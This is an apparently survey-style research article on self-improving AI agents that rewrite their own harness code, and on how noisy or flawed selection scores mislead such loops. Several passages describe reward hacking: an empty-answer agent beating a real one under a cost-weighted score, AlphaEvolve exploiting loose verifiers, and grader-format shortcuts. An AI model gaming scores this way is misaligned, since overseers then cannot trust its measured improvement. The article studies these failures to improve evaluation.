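# Reward signal quality and gaming in self-improving AI agents

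## How an agent-rewriting loop works

A self-improving AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that gets better because an automatic loop repeatedly rewrites it and tests the result. In most of the systems discussed here, the language model stays frozen. The loop changes the layer around it, called the harness or scaffold: the instructions the model receives, the tools it can call, the notes it carries from one step to the next, and the code that decides what happens after each reply. The model and its harness together make up the agent. In their survey of the field, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that editing the harness is typically faster than updating the model and easier to reverse.

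Such edits can help a lot even though the model does the thinking, because the model can only open files, change code or run tests through the tools that the harness gives it. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), a paper on one such loop, points out that how well the model does these things depends heavily on those tools. A clumsy editing tool, for example, wastes effort on every task.

In each round of the loop, a proposer, which may be a separate model or the agent itself, writes a changed version of the agent. An evaluator then gives the new version's behaviour a numerical score, called the selection score. The evaluator includes everything used to produce that score, including the tasks, the tests, the grading code and any model that acts as a judge. A selector then uses the score to decide which version the next round builds on.

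### One round, step by step

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a simple agent-rewriting loop. The first agent could open and close files, run shell commands, do arithmetic and hand parts of a job to sub-agents. It could change a file only by rewriting the whole file, which is slow and uses a lot of tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

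In each round, the loop runs the current agent on a fixed set of tasks and stores the results. The best-scoring version so far then reads the records of past versions, finds something to improve, and edits its own source code. The loop runs the edited version on the same tasks. If it beats the best earlier score, later rounds start from it. Otherwise, the loop archives it and returns to the previous best version. In early rounds, the agent gave itself tools that replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and in round 9 it wrote a tool that finds where a program defines a given name.

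The score blended accuracy with thrift. For a benchmark score *p* between 0 and 1, a cost of *c* dollars and a running time of *t* seconds, the utility of a version was

U = 0.5 *p* + 0.25 (1 − min(1, *c*/10)) + 0.25 (1 − min(1, *t*/300)),

and an agent that ran out of time on a task lost half of it. So a version could win by solving more, or by solving as much for less money or in less time.

Fifteen rounds cost about $7,000 in model fees. On 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults to repair, the share solved rose unevenly from 17% at the start to 53% in round 14. The first rewrite raised the score on a file-editing test from 0.82 to 0.87 but lowered the SWE-bench share to 14%. That share stayed between 44% and 47% in rounds 9 to 12, then fell to 27% in round 13, one round before the 53% result. The thirteenth rewrite may have made the agent worse, but part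 of the drop may also have been chance, because a language model rarely takes the same path through a task twice and the procedure called for one evaluation per version. The published figures are not enough to settle this, and the selector had no other information.

### From proof to measurement

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical machine that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite helps. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial program, what it knows of its environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for what counts as success. A built-in searcher generates candidate rewrites together with proofs. The machine carries out a rewrite once it has proved that switching now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes continuing the search and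 perhaps finding something better later, so a rewrite that passes is the best one available, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

The proof requirement means the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements with no proof, and a machine with limited time will miss many proofs that do exist. For an agent built on a language model, such proofs are unattainable in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests. A tool tuned to one setup may confuse the agent in another, even though adding it seems like an obvious improvement, and nobody can derive the outcome from the code. The paper's system, like that of Robeyns and colleagues, tests the new version on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof.

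Using a score instead of a proof makes the loop workable, but selection then depends entirely on the score. A proof holds for every future that the axioms allow, while a score records only how one version did on some tasks on one occasion. The selector uses that result as if it settled whether the version is an improvement.

At least one loop has improved an agent without scoring its candidates. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) presents ELITE, a system that proposes several changes, implements each one separately, reads the resulting programs and combines the compatible changes in a single new version, without running any candidate on a benchmark task. It raised a coding agent's score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 85.6%. Two loops that do score their candidates reached 86.7% and 88.3%, so in that setting the scores inside the loop added between one and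 three points. Someone still had to measure the 85.6%, and a model still had to choose what to merge by reading the code, but the result is a reason not to credit the selector with everything a loop achieves.

### One incumbent or an archive

The loop of Robeyns and colleagues stores every version but always builds on the one with the highest score, a method called hill-climbing. The alternative is to keep an archive of earlier versions, any of which may become the parent of a new one. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 20% to 50%, uses an archive. A version's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has, but never reaches zero. To enter the archive, a version must compile and still be able to edit code, but it doesn't have to outscore any other version.

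The argument for keeping an archive is that a rewrite that lowers the score now may make a later gain possible. The ancestry of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent contains two such dips, at rounds 4 and 56 of 80, and a rule that kept only the best version so far would have discarded both. Zhang and colleagues also ran their system without an archive, and it did worse on both of their benchmarks. However, that variant always built on the latest working version, even if it scored worse than the one before, so a poor rewrite held back every version after it. Hill-climbing avoids this problem by returning to the best version found, so the comparison is only limited evidence that an archive beats hill-climbing.

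If the loop keeps a single incumbent, a version with a lucky score stays in place until a later one scores higher, through luck or real improvement. If the loop keeps an archive, that version gets more offspring than its quality justifies, but other lines continue. The person running the loop still has to pick one agent at the end, usually by score.

### Evolving an agent and evolving a program

The same kind of loop can work on something simpler than an agent. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system whose main loop fits in six lines of code. It draws a parent program from a database along with a few others for inspiration, builds a prompt, has a language model write an edit, applies the edit, runs the evaluator, and stores the child with its score. Each candidate is a program for one problem, such as constructing the largest possible graph with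 a given property. The evaluator runs the program, checks that the graph has the property, and returns the graph's size. Because the language model isn't involved in this step, a program without randomness produces the same graph and score each time it runs.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and describes the system's evaluator as a deterministic piece of code. That is nearly right, but scores can still vary because some of the evolved programs are randomised searches with time limits. For matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues ran each candidate from several random starting points and scored it on the best result and on the share of starts that reached it. Repeating such runs takes only ordinary computing time, so the remaining variation is comparatively easy to average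 out.

Scoring an agent means running the language model again on every task, through many steps, and a small difference early on can change the outcome. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), which reports 1,030 independent runs of seven agent-rewriting methods, draws the same contrast between program evolution, which has shown steadily accumulating gains in several fields, and agent evolution, which often stalls. It attributes the stalling to noisy evaluation and leaves open whether noise also limits program evolution. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, where 49 had been the best for 56 years, but such successes are poor evidence that a loop that rewrites agents will improve as easily.

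Five benchmarks recur in experiments on these loops:

- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software issues from Python projects, which human reviewers checked for clarity and fair tests, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains.
- Polyglot has 225 hard exercises in six programming languages from the teaching site Exercism, according to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*.
- Terminal-Bench has hard, realistic tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer's terminal.
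- KernelBench, by Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), has 250 machine-learning workloads for which the model must write code for graphics processors that gives the same results faster.
- ALE-Bench, by Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025), has 40 optimisation problems from programming contests, such as routing deliveries, with no known best answer, so the score is the quality of the solution.

KernelBench and ALE-Bench can be used in either kind of loop, to evolve a single fast program directly or to evolve an agent that writes fast programs. In the second case, each program's score may be steady, but the agent will write a different program next time, so the agent's score still varies between runs.

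### Noise and misdirection

A score can be too noisy to show which version is better. Suppose the current version solves each task with probability 50% and a rewrite solves it with probability 54%. On 50 tasks, with one attempt at each, the worse version scores higher about 31% of the time, and the two tie about 7% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues model an observed score as the agent's true quality plus an error that averages out to zero over repeated evaluations. The spread of that error is the evaluation noise. They define an evaluation's resolution as the smallest true improvement it can reliably distinguish from noise. The number of tasks and repeats needed for a given resolution can be calculated. When improvements are smaller than the resolution, selecting between candidates is guesswork. On Terminal-Bench, a selector that saw one attempt per candidate picked the better of two candidates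 49.7% of the time.

The other failure is misdirection, in which a steady score rewards the wrong thing. For example, the utility formula of Robeyns and colleagues adds terms for success, cost and time. An agent that solves 30% of its tasks, at $4 and 150 seconds each, scores 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.125 = 0.425. An agent that immediately submits an empty answer, at almost no cost, scores higher, with 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

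This did not happen in the actual run. The first agent scored roughly 0.59 by the same formula, well above the do-nothing agent, because it already did well on the easier tests. With only the harder tasks, the selector could have chosen the empty answer every time.

Repeating evaluations reduces errors caused by noise but doesn't fix a bad scoring formula. In the noise example, evaluating each version ten times cut the worse version's chance of coming out ahead from 31% to about 10%, but the do-nothing agent would still score 0.5 after ten evaluations. Even the Gödel machine doesn't protect against a bad formula, because its proofs are relative to the utility function in its axioms. If that function were bad, the machine would prove that a bad rewrite is worth making.

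Gaming, or reward hacking, occurs when a loop raises the score without the improvement that the score was meant to measure. Selection on a flawed score is enough to cause it, even if nobody intends it. Exact scoring does not prevent it, since Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in verifiers that checked a condition only approximately. An evaluator can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models did not consistently solve. The audit found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, despite the earlier human review.

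Noise and misdirection also interact, which is probably Zeng and colleagues' most useful finding for anyone running such a loop. A noisy evaluation hides small improvements, so the loop mostly accepts changes with large effects. One of the easiest ways to produce a large effect is an evaluation shortcut, a behaviour that the evaluator rewards on many tasks even though it does not solve them better. A typical shortcut is to write every answer in the one format that the grader accepts. When Zeng and colleagues added only the one-sentence rule that seemed most responsible for a reported gain to the original agent's instructions, it recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

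## Choosing a task whose score predicts further improvement

In the loop of Robeyns and colleagues, the agent with the highest score writes the next version. The score measures how well an agent solves the benchmark's problems, but the loop also depends on how well the agent writes its successors. Selecting on the score improves both skills if they rise together, but otherwise the loop can accumulate agents that solve problems well and write poor successors.

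Whether an agent's task score and its ability to improve itself rise together depends partly on the task. Rewriting an agent is itself a coding job, which makes a coding benchmark a plausible choice, though the evidence only partly supports it. The link is much weaker outside coding.

### An improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, described an early loop of this kind. It revises a program called an improver, which takes a solution to some problem and uses a language model to produce a better one:

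*s′* = *I*(*u*, *s*, *L*).

Here *I* is the improver, *s* the initial solution, *L* the language model and *u* a utility function that scores solutions. The first improver prompted the model for several candidate improvements and returned the one with the highest utility.

To score an improver, STOP averages the utility of the solutions it produces over a collection *D* of problems. This average is the meta-utility:

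*û*(*I*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*)), summed over the pairs (*u*, *s*) in *D*.

In each round, the current improver receives its own source code as the solution to improve, with *û* as the utility function:

*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*).

The meta-utility scores an improver on how well it improves ordinary programs, but the next round uses that improver to improve itself. Zelikman and colleagues offered an intuition for why the skill should carry over, but warned that an improver that gets better at improving other programs may not get better at improving itself.

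The main test problem was learning parity with noise. A program is given ten-bit strings, each labeled by whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and must then label new strings. A few of the labels it is given are wrong. With GPT-4, the average score on unseen instances across five runs rose over the rounds of self-improvement. With GPT-3.5, the average fell, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%. Scores also fell with the open model Mixtral, though more gradually.

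Before any self-improvement, the improver scored 65% with GPT-3.5 and 61% with GPT-4. Anyone choosing a model by that initial score would have picked GPT-3.5, whose scores then fell during self-improvement.

GPT-3.5, for example, sometimes failed by writing an improver that replaced strings at random, with a low probability for each line of code. These replacements often left a short solution to the parity problem intact, but they were more likely to break the improver's longer code. The meta-utility could therefore fail to reflect damage that mattered in the next round. A scoring task similar in length and complexity to rewriting the improver would be more likely to expose such a fault.

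When self-improvement worked, the resulting improver could also be useful on other problems. Zelikman and colleagues took an improver from the fourth round with GPT-4 and applied it unchanged to five other problems, where it beat the original improver every time. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on random logic formulas, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem of assigning facilities to locations. They had picked one of the better improvers for this test, so the results reflect a good run rather than a typical one.

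### Coding as a stand-in for self-modification

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to a complete coding agent. Its key assumption, which Zhang and colleagues state explicitly, is that a higher score on a coding benchmark indicates better coding ability, and hence a better ability to self-modify. Their design makes this assumption more plausible by narrowing the agent's task. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the logs of the parent agent's failures and proposes one new feature. The parent only has to implement that feature in its own code, which is close to what the benchmark tests.

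The chance that an agent becomes a parent is proportional to a weight *w*, calculated from its score *α* (the share of tasks it solved) and the number *n* of its offspring that can still edit code:

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*).

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5, while one that solves 20% gets about 0.047. After nine working offspring, the 50% agent's weight falls to 0.05, so the two are about equally likely to become parents. The formula ignores how good those offspring are, so the weight falls equally fast whether they are excellent or mediocre.

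The main run raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds, each of which produced one new agent. It took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. The agents gained tools for viewing selected lines of a file and replacing single strings. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

A loop that tries many changes can find better agents without getting better at finding them. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues ran a variant in which the original agent wrote every change, even after the archive contained better agents. This variant reached 39.0%, a gain of 19 points compared with the full system's 30. The remaining 11 points are the evidence that rewriting skill improved along with coding skill. However, the full system also cost more than twice as much as the variant, which cost about $10,000.

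The share of new agents that could still edit code is a more direct sign of rewriting skill. It was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% when the original agent wrote every change. But it was also 32.5% in the variant without an archive, where each agent rewrote itself. So self-rewriting alone can't explain the difference, and the choice of parents must have mattered too.

The variant without an archive reached 23.0% on SWE-bench. An appendix reports a fairer test of archives against hill-climbing, using a variant that always took the highest-scoring agent as the parent. This variant reached 39.7%, about ten points below the full system. The variants finished in the same order on Polyglot, where three repeats of the full system gave a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If SWE-bench runs vary by a similar amount, a ten-point gap is unlikely to be luck.

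The hill-climbing result also suggests that the score does not reliably predict which agents will produce good successors. If it did, always building on the top scorer should have worked well, but this strategy fell short, and the best agent's ancestry included two dips in score.

In other tests, the gains in coding carried over to different models and benchmarks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used during the run, the starting agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, against 14.2% for the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0% for the starting agent.

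The Polyglot agent's gains mostly disappeared when the model changed. It scored 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 32.0% for the starting agent, and 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 35.6%. Each difference is about three of the 225 tasks. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence of generality, but the differences could easily be noise. All of these tests measure task skill, so they don't show whether the agent can write better successors with a new model.

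The system of Robeyns and colleagues relies on the assumption even more heavily, because the top-scoring agent always writes the next version. Cost and speed make up half of the score, so an agent could be chosen to write the next version because it was cheap and quick. They also noticed that a poor first proposal often lowered the quality of later ones, an effect that is hard to predict from a benchmark score.

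A separate experiment used two reasoning question sets, AIME 2024 for competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond for graduate-level science. The agent hardly improved. In many runs, it just passed the question to a sub-agent built on o3-mini, which already did well on both sets. When the model does nearly all the work by itself, different harnesses get similar scores, so the selector has little basis for choosing between them. A useful task is therefore one where the harness affects the score.

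### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, measured how well an agent's score predicts what comes after it. They use the biological term clade for an agent together with all its descendants, and clade metaproductivity (CMP) for the promise of that whole branch. Suppose the search continues from the current tree *T*, under a policy *π* for choosing what to do next, until the budget runs out and leaves a final tree *T*ᴮ. The clade metaproductivity of agent *a* is then

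CMP(*T*, *a*) = E[max *U*(*a′*)], with the maximum over all *a′* in the clade of *a* in *T*ᴮ,

where *U* is an agent's true success rate. In words, it is the expected quality of the best agent that the branch will eventually contain. This version of the formula assumes that the final choice picks the truly best agent. A mediocre agent can have a high CMP if its code is easy to improve or if it is good at improving code.

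Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, knowing the exact CMP would be enough to reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. In that setting, only the final agent's score counts, evaluations are repeatable, proofs use no budget and every rewrite uses one unit. The theorem is a good reason to aim for high CMP, but nobody knows its exact value during a real search.

The system estimates it by dividing the total number of tasks that the agent and its descendants have passed by the total number they have attempted. For example, if agent A passed 4 of 10 tasks and its two children passed 12 of 20 and 9 of 20, the estimate for A is 25/50, or 50%. If agent B passed 6 of 10 but its children passed only 5 of 20 and 7 of 20, its estimate is 18/50, or 36%. Selecting on the agents' own scores alone would favor B.

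This estimate is an average, but the definition uses a maximum. The system narrows the gap by giving more tests to agents that are doing well, which weights the pooled average towards the best members of the clade.

It then chooses which agent to modify by Thompson sampling, a method for balancing options that look good against options that have had few trials. For each agent, the system draws a random number from a beta distribution, a probability distribution over success rates between 0 and 1, with parameters

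*τ*(1 + passes in the clade) and *τ*(1 + failures in the clade).

The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. An agent with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes wins. The factor *τ* is the total budget divided by the budget that remains. It starts at 1 and grows, which narrows the distributions and shifts the search from exploring towards exploiting. If A and B were the only candidates, B would win about 8% of the draws at the start. With the same results but half the budget used, it would win about 2%.

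The system also separates creating agents from testing them. Each test is a single task, and the system chooses which agent takes it by a similar draw based only on each agent's own results. It creates a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents in the tree. After 800 tests, the tree has about 55 agents, with an average of roughly 15 tests each. An agent's own score is still very uncertain after 15 tests, which makes evidence from its relatives more valuable.

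To check the estimate, Wang and colleagues took the finished trees from three methods and measured how closely each method's selection guide correlated with the best score among an agent's descendants. The guide was the agent's own score for the Darwin Gödel Machine and the system of Robeyns and colleagues, and the pooled estimate for the new system. The pooled estimate was computed without the agent's own results and without the branch containing the best descendant, because that descendant's results would otherwise have helped predict its own score. The table shows the correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. The weighted figures give more weight to predictions based on more tests.

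| Guide to selection | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (Robeyns and colleagues' system) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Pooled clade estimate | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

Squaring the weighted correlations shows that an agent's own score accounted for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score. Noise probably explains part of this weakness, because using scores from only a few dozen tasks would lower the correlation even if task skill predicted successors perfectly. The low correlations therefore don't prove that agents that are good at coding tasks are bad at rewriting agents, but a selector that has only the noisy scores still can't predict successors well.

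The comparison also favours the clade estimate in some ways. Each method's correlation comes from the tree it grew, so the three correlations cover different sets of agents. The clade estimate's advantage on SWE-bench is also much smaller in the unweighted figures. The estimate can only improve on an agent's own score once the agent has descendants, because a new agent has no descendants' results to pool.

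Wang and colleagues then ran all three methods from the same starting agent with a limit of 800 tests. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, where the starting agent scored 40%, the system of Robeyns and colleagues reached 50.0% (30 tasks), the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% (32) and the clade-based system 56.7% (34). The system of Robeyns and colleagues ran into repeated errors after 360 tests. The clade-based system also came first on Polyglot, with 30.5% against 27.1% and 25.4% for the other two. Its two-task lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench is too small to establish that it finds better agents. The time saving was clearer. The clade-based system used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231, though some of the saving came from running many operations in parallel.

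A larger run of 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that were not used in the search, the agent scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent. SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, scored 39.6% with the same model. The clade-based search therefore produced a real coding gain and roughly matched good human design. *Mendel Gödel Machine* keeps the clade-based rule for choosing parents but changes the evidence a parent sees when it writes an edit.

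### Tasks other than coding

In a coding loop, every task gives the agent practice at something close to rewriting its own code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that this isn't true in other domains, since an agent that became better at writing poetry, for instance, would not necessarily become better at modifying its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a further problem outside coding, because its procedure for proposing changes was written by people for coding agents and the loop can't alter it.

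Their solution, called a hyperagent, puts two parts into one editable program. A task agent does the benchmark task, and a meta agent, acting as the proposer, rewrites the program, including its own code. The loop still keeps an archive, and in the main experiments the program cannot change the rules for selection and evaluation.

On Polyglot, this system did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine, raising the score on the full benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7%. Two other tasks were further from programming. In paper review, the agent had to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. In robot reward design, it wrote the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. The loop selected agents by how well the robot learned to walk forward, while the held-out test required a formula that would make it raise its body as high as possible.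 The table gives median held-out scores from five runs of each method.

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as built for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, with the original meta agent throughout | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

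The starting score of 0.0 in paper review is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answer in the required format, so even correct judgements scored zero. One later version accepted 94% of the papers and still got 52% right, so much of the rise to 0.710 came from learning how to submit an answer. An existing reviewing agent, which scored 0.630, is a fairer baseline.

The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine did nearly as well as the hyperagents, and the differences were not statistically significant. An editable improvement procedure thus removed the need to adapt the loop to each task by hand, but there is no firm evidence that it worked better than adapting it by hand.

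Improving the meta agent mattered far more in paper review than in the similar coding test. In coding, the original agent achieved 19 of the 30 points of gain by itself. In paper review, the original meta agent usually failed even to fix the output format. This was partly because the task gave the meta agent no practice, and partly because the researchers had deliberately made the original version very simple.

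Later results on scientific tasks are less encouraging. *RecurSciBench* (2026) tested four self-improving systems, including Hyperagents, on 20 held-out tasks in data-driven research. Across 24 evolved versions, overall performance changed by between −3.34% and +2.62%, and half of the versions got worse. Hyperagents improved overall in only two cases. Every evolved version did worse on at least 8 of the 20 tasks. Making the proposer editable evidently doesn't guarantee that the agents it produces will do well on new problems.

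### Putting the agent in charge of the loop

A rising score during a run can't show whether the proposer is getting better, because the agent it works on is changing too. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, give the example of two agents that both score zero. Any proposer would raise one agent's score by 0.1 and the other's by 0.8. If an early proposer works on the agent that gains 0.1 and a later proposer works on the agent that gains 0.8, the later proposer appears to be 0.7 better, although the two proposers are equally good. Gains can also shrink near the top of a benchmark even as the proposer improves.

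The remedy is a swap test, in which an earlier and a later proposer each start from the same agent with the same budget, and the experimenter compares the successors they produce on held-out tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's variant with a fixed proposer is not a swap test, because the two runs soon work on different agents. Swap tests are rare. Chen and colleagues found 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure. Of these, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared earlier and later procedures from the same starting point with the same budget.

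Zhang, Zhao and colleagues made a similar comparison using a measure called improvement@k. A fixed meta agent gets *k* attempts to improve a given task agent. Improvement@k is the gain in held-out score from that task agent to the best successor, which the experimenter selects using separate validation tasks. They applied hyperagents evolved on paper review and robot reward design to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

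With 50 attempts, the original meta agent achieved a median gain of 0.0 and the evolved hyperagents achieved 0.630. Transferring only the evolved meta agent, with the original task agent as the starting point, gave 0.620, while transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.100. Almost all the benefit came from the evolved meta agent. The evolved programs recorded scores across versions and stored notes on which changes had helped, and both features are useful for any task.

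These gains also start from a score of 0.0 caused by the wrong output format, so part of the improvement came from the easy step of fixing the format. The advantage faded in longer runs. After 200 rounds in which the meta agent could keep changing, the loop reached 0.640 when it started from the transferred hyperagents and 0.610 when it started from the original one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evolved proposer clearly helped the loop improve faster at first, but it may not have raised the score the loop could eventually reach.

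This experiment shows that a loop can produce a better proposer. It doesn't show that the top scorer is the one to choose, because the researchers picked which hyperagents to transfer by how much their descendants had improved. To test whether higher scorers produce better successors, an experimenter would need to take several agents with different scores from the same archive and have each rewrite the same starting agent. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends comparing proposers by evaluation calls, tokens and computing time, since proposers can use very different amounts of these in the same number of rounds.

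Each agent needs to be tested several times. When *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compared an evolved proposer with a human-built one, three runs of each were too few to show which was better. Repeated tests are affordable if the task is cheap. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, scoring one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350 on SWE-bench and $5 on Polyglot, which was run with a cheaper model. If higher-scoring agents don't write better successors, the loop can still use the score to choose which agent to deploy, but it should choose its proposer by the quality of the successors each agent writes.

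## How large an evaluation must be to detect an improvement

A proposer may write a better agent, but the loop does not benefit if the evaluation cannot distinguish that agent from a worse one. According to the resolution hypothesis of Zeng and colleagues, proposers already write helpful changes, and the bottleneck is identifying them. The required size of an evaluation depends on how much its scores vary by chance.

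### Evaluation noise and run-to-run variance

Let *Y* be an agent's true quality and *Ŷ* the score from one evaluation. Evaluation noise is not the only reason why a reported *Ŷ* could have come out differently. A second run of the same loop would also have produced a different agent, with a different *Y*. The variances from these two sources add up:

Var(*Ŷ*) = σ² + τ².

σ is the standard deviation of the evaluation noise, and τ is the standard deviation in true quality between agents from independent runs. If σ is 3 points and τ is 4, a score from one run and one evaluation has a standard deviation of 5 points, because the variances add (9 + 16 = 25).

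A selector comparing two existing versions only has to account for σ, because both agents are fixed. A researcher comparing two methods also has to account for the other term, because each run of a method produces a new agent.

To measure the two terms, Zeng and colleagues ran seven methods with up to six models on four benchmarks. Four methods rewrite text that the agent reads, such as instructions or stored memories, and three rewrite the wider harness. Besides Terminal-Bench, the benchmarks were ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation), SpreadsheetBench (editing workbooks) and OfficeQA (questions about US Treasury documents). The researchers ran each method at least eight times in each setting and ran each resulting agent on the test tasks eight or sixteen times. The 1,030 runs involved more than 2.1 million test attempts.

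Evaluation noise was between 1.0 and 3.7 points on the first three benchmarks and reached 4.5 on Terminal-Bench. Run-to-run variation ranged much more widely, from 0 to 12.3 points. It was usually below 2 points on Terminal-Bench, so most of the uncertainty there came from evaluation noise. On ALFWorld, the two were often similar in size.

Task order can also change the agent that a self-improvement loop produces. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) re-examined two methods that save written memories from a stream of tasks. When the tasks were shuffled, performance fell by 4.5% instead of rising by the expected 1.5%.

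### Runs needed to compare two methods

For a true difference of Δ points between two methods, the number of independent runs needed per method is

*N* ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (τ² + σ²) / Δ².

The 1.96 allows a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). The factor of 2 accounts for the noise in both methods' averages.

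On Terminal-Bench, the typical combined standard deviation was 4.1 points. To detect a difference of 3.4 points, a researcher needs 2 × 7.84 × 16.8 / 11.6, or about 23 runs per method. Detecting half that difference would take four times as many runs.

The 3.4 points are the median lead that new methods claimed over their strongest competitors in Zeng and colleagues' survey of 171 results from nine papers. None of those results included a variance estimate, and only six were averaged over more than one run. The table shows how many runs per method are needed to detect the lower-quartile, median and upper-quartile leads. The last column assumes the researcher evaluates each agent many times, which removes σ² and leaves only τ².

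| Benchmark | 1.2 points | 3.4 points | 6.6 points | 3.4 points, many evaluations per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 6 | 3 |

The drop from 23 runs to 3 on Terminal-Bench matters in practice because one run of a loop on that benchmark used about 43 million tokens. At that rate, 23 runs of each of two methods would use about 2 billion tokens, not counting those needed to test the results. Re-evaluating a few agents many times usually uses fewer tokens than running the loop again. Re-evaluation helps less on ALFWorld, because the agents themselves differ from run to run.

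When each of the four text-rewriting methods was run once and evaluated once, the truly best method ranked first in the results table 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench, compared with 25% for random guessing. On the other three benchmarks it ranked first between 51% and 73% of the time, so such tables give some information there, but they are less precise than their decimal places imply.

### Tasks needed to compare two versions

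In a self-improvement loop, the selector has to judge one rewrite at a time, usually on a small evaluation budget. The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues used staged evaluation, which runs more tests on agents that look promising. On SWE-bench, each new agent first attempted 10 tasks, mainly to check that it could still edit code. If it could, it attempted 50 more. Only an agent that solved over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranked among the top two in the archive attempted another 140, for a total of 200.

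A simple way to estimate the noise at each stage is to treat every task as an independent draw with the same chance of success *p*. The standard error of the score on *n* tasks is then √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The table applies this formula to two agents that each solve about 40% of tasks. The last column shows the resolution, using the same 5% and 80% criteria as before.

| Tasks | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference reliably detected |
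|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 points | 21.9 points | 61 points |
| 60 | 6.3 points | 8.9 points | 25 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 4.9 points | 14 points |

By this estimate, 60 tasks were enough to detect the run's total gain of 30 points, but too few to confirm the gain from a typical single rewrite. The 60-task score is still useful, because if a rewrite truly adds 5 points, the better agent scores higher roughly 70% of the time. A loop that tests many versions can make progress using many such weak judgements, provided that no single mistake is permanent.

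The estimate also doesn't account for both agents attempting the same tasks, which helps the selector. Suppose neither agent can ever solve half of the 60 tasks. On the other half, the current agent succeeds 80% of the time and the rewrite 90%, so their true scores are 40% and 45%. The simple formula gives a standard error of 9.0 points for the difference, because it assumes each agent drew its own tasks, so one could have drawn more of the impossible ones. Comparing the agents task by task removes that source of error and reduces the standard error to 4.6 points. Without pairing, the evaluation would need almost four times as many tasks to reach the same standard error.

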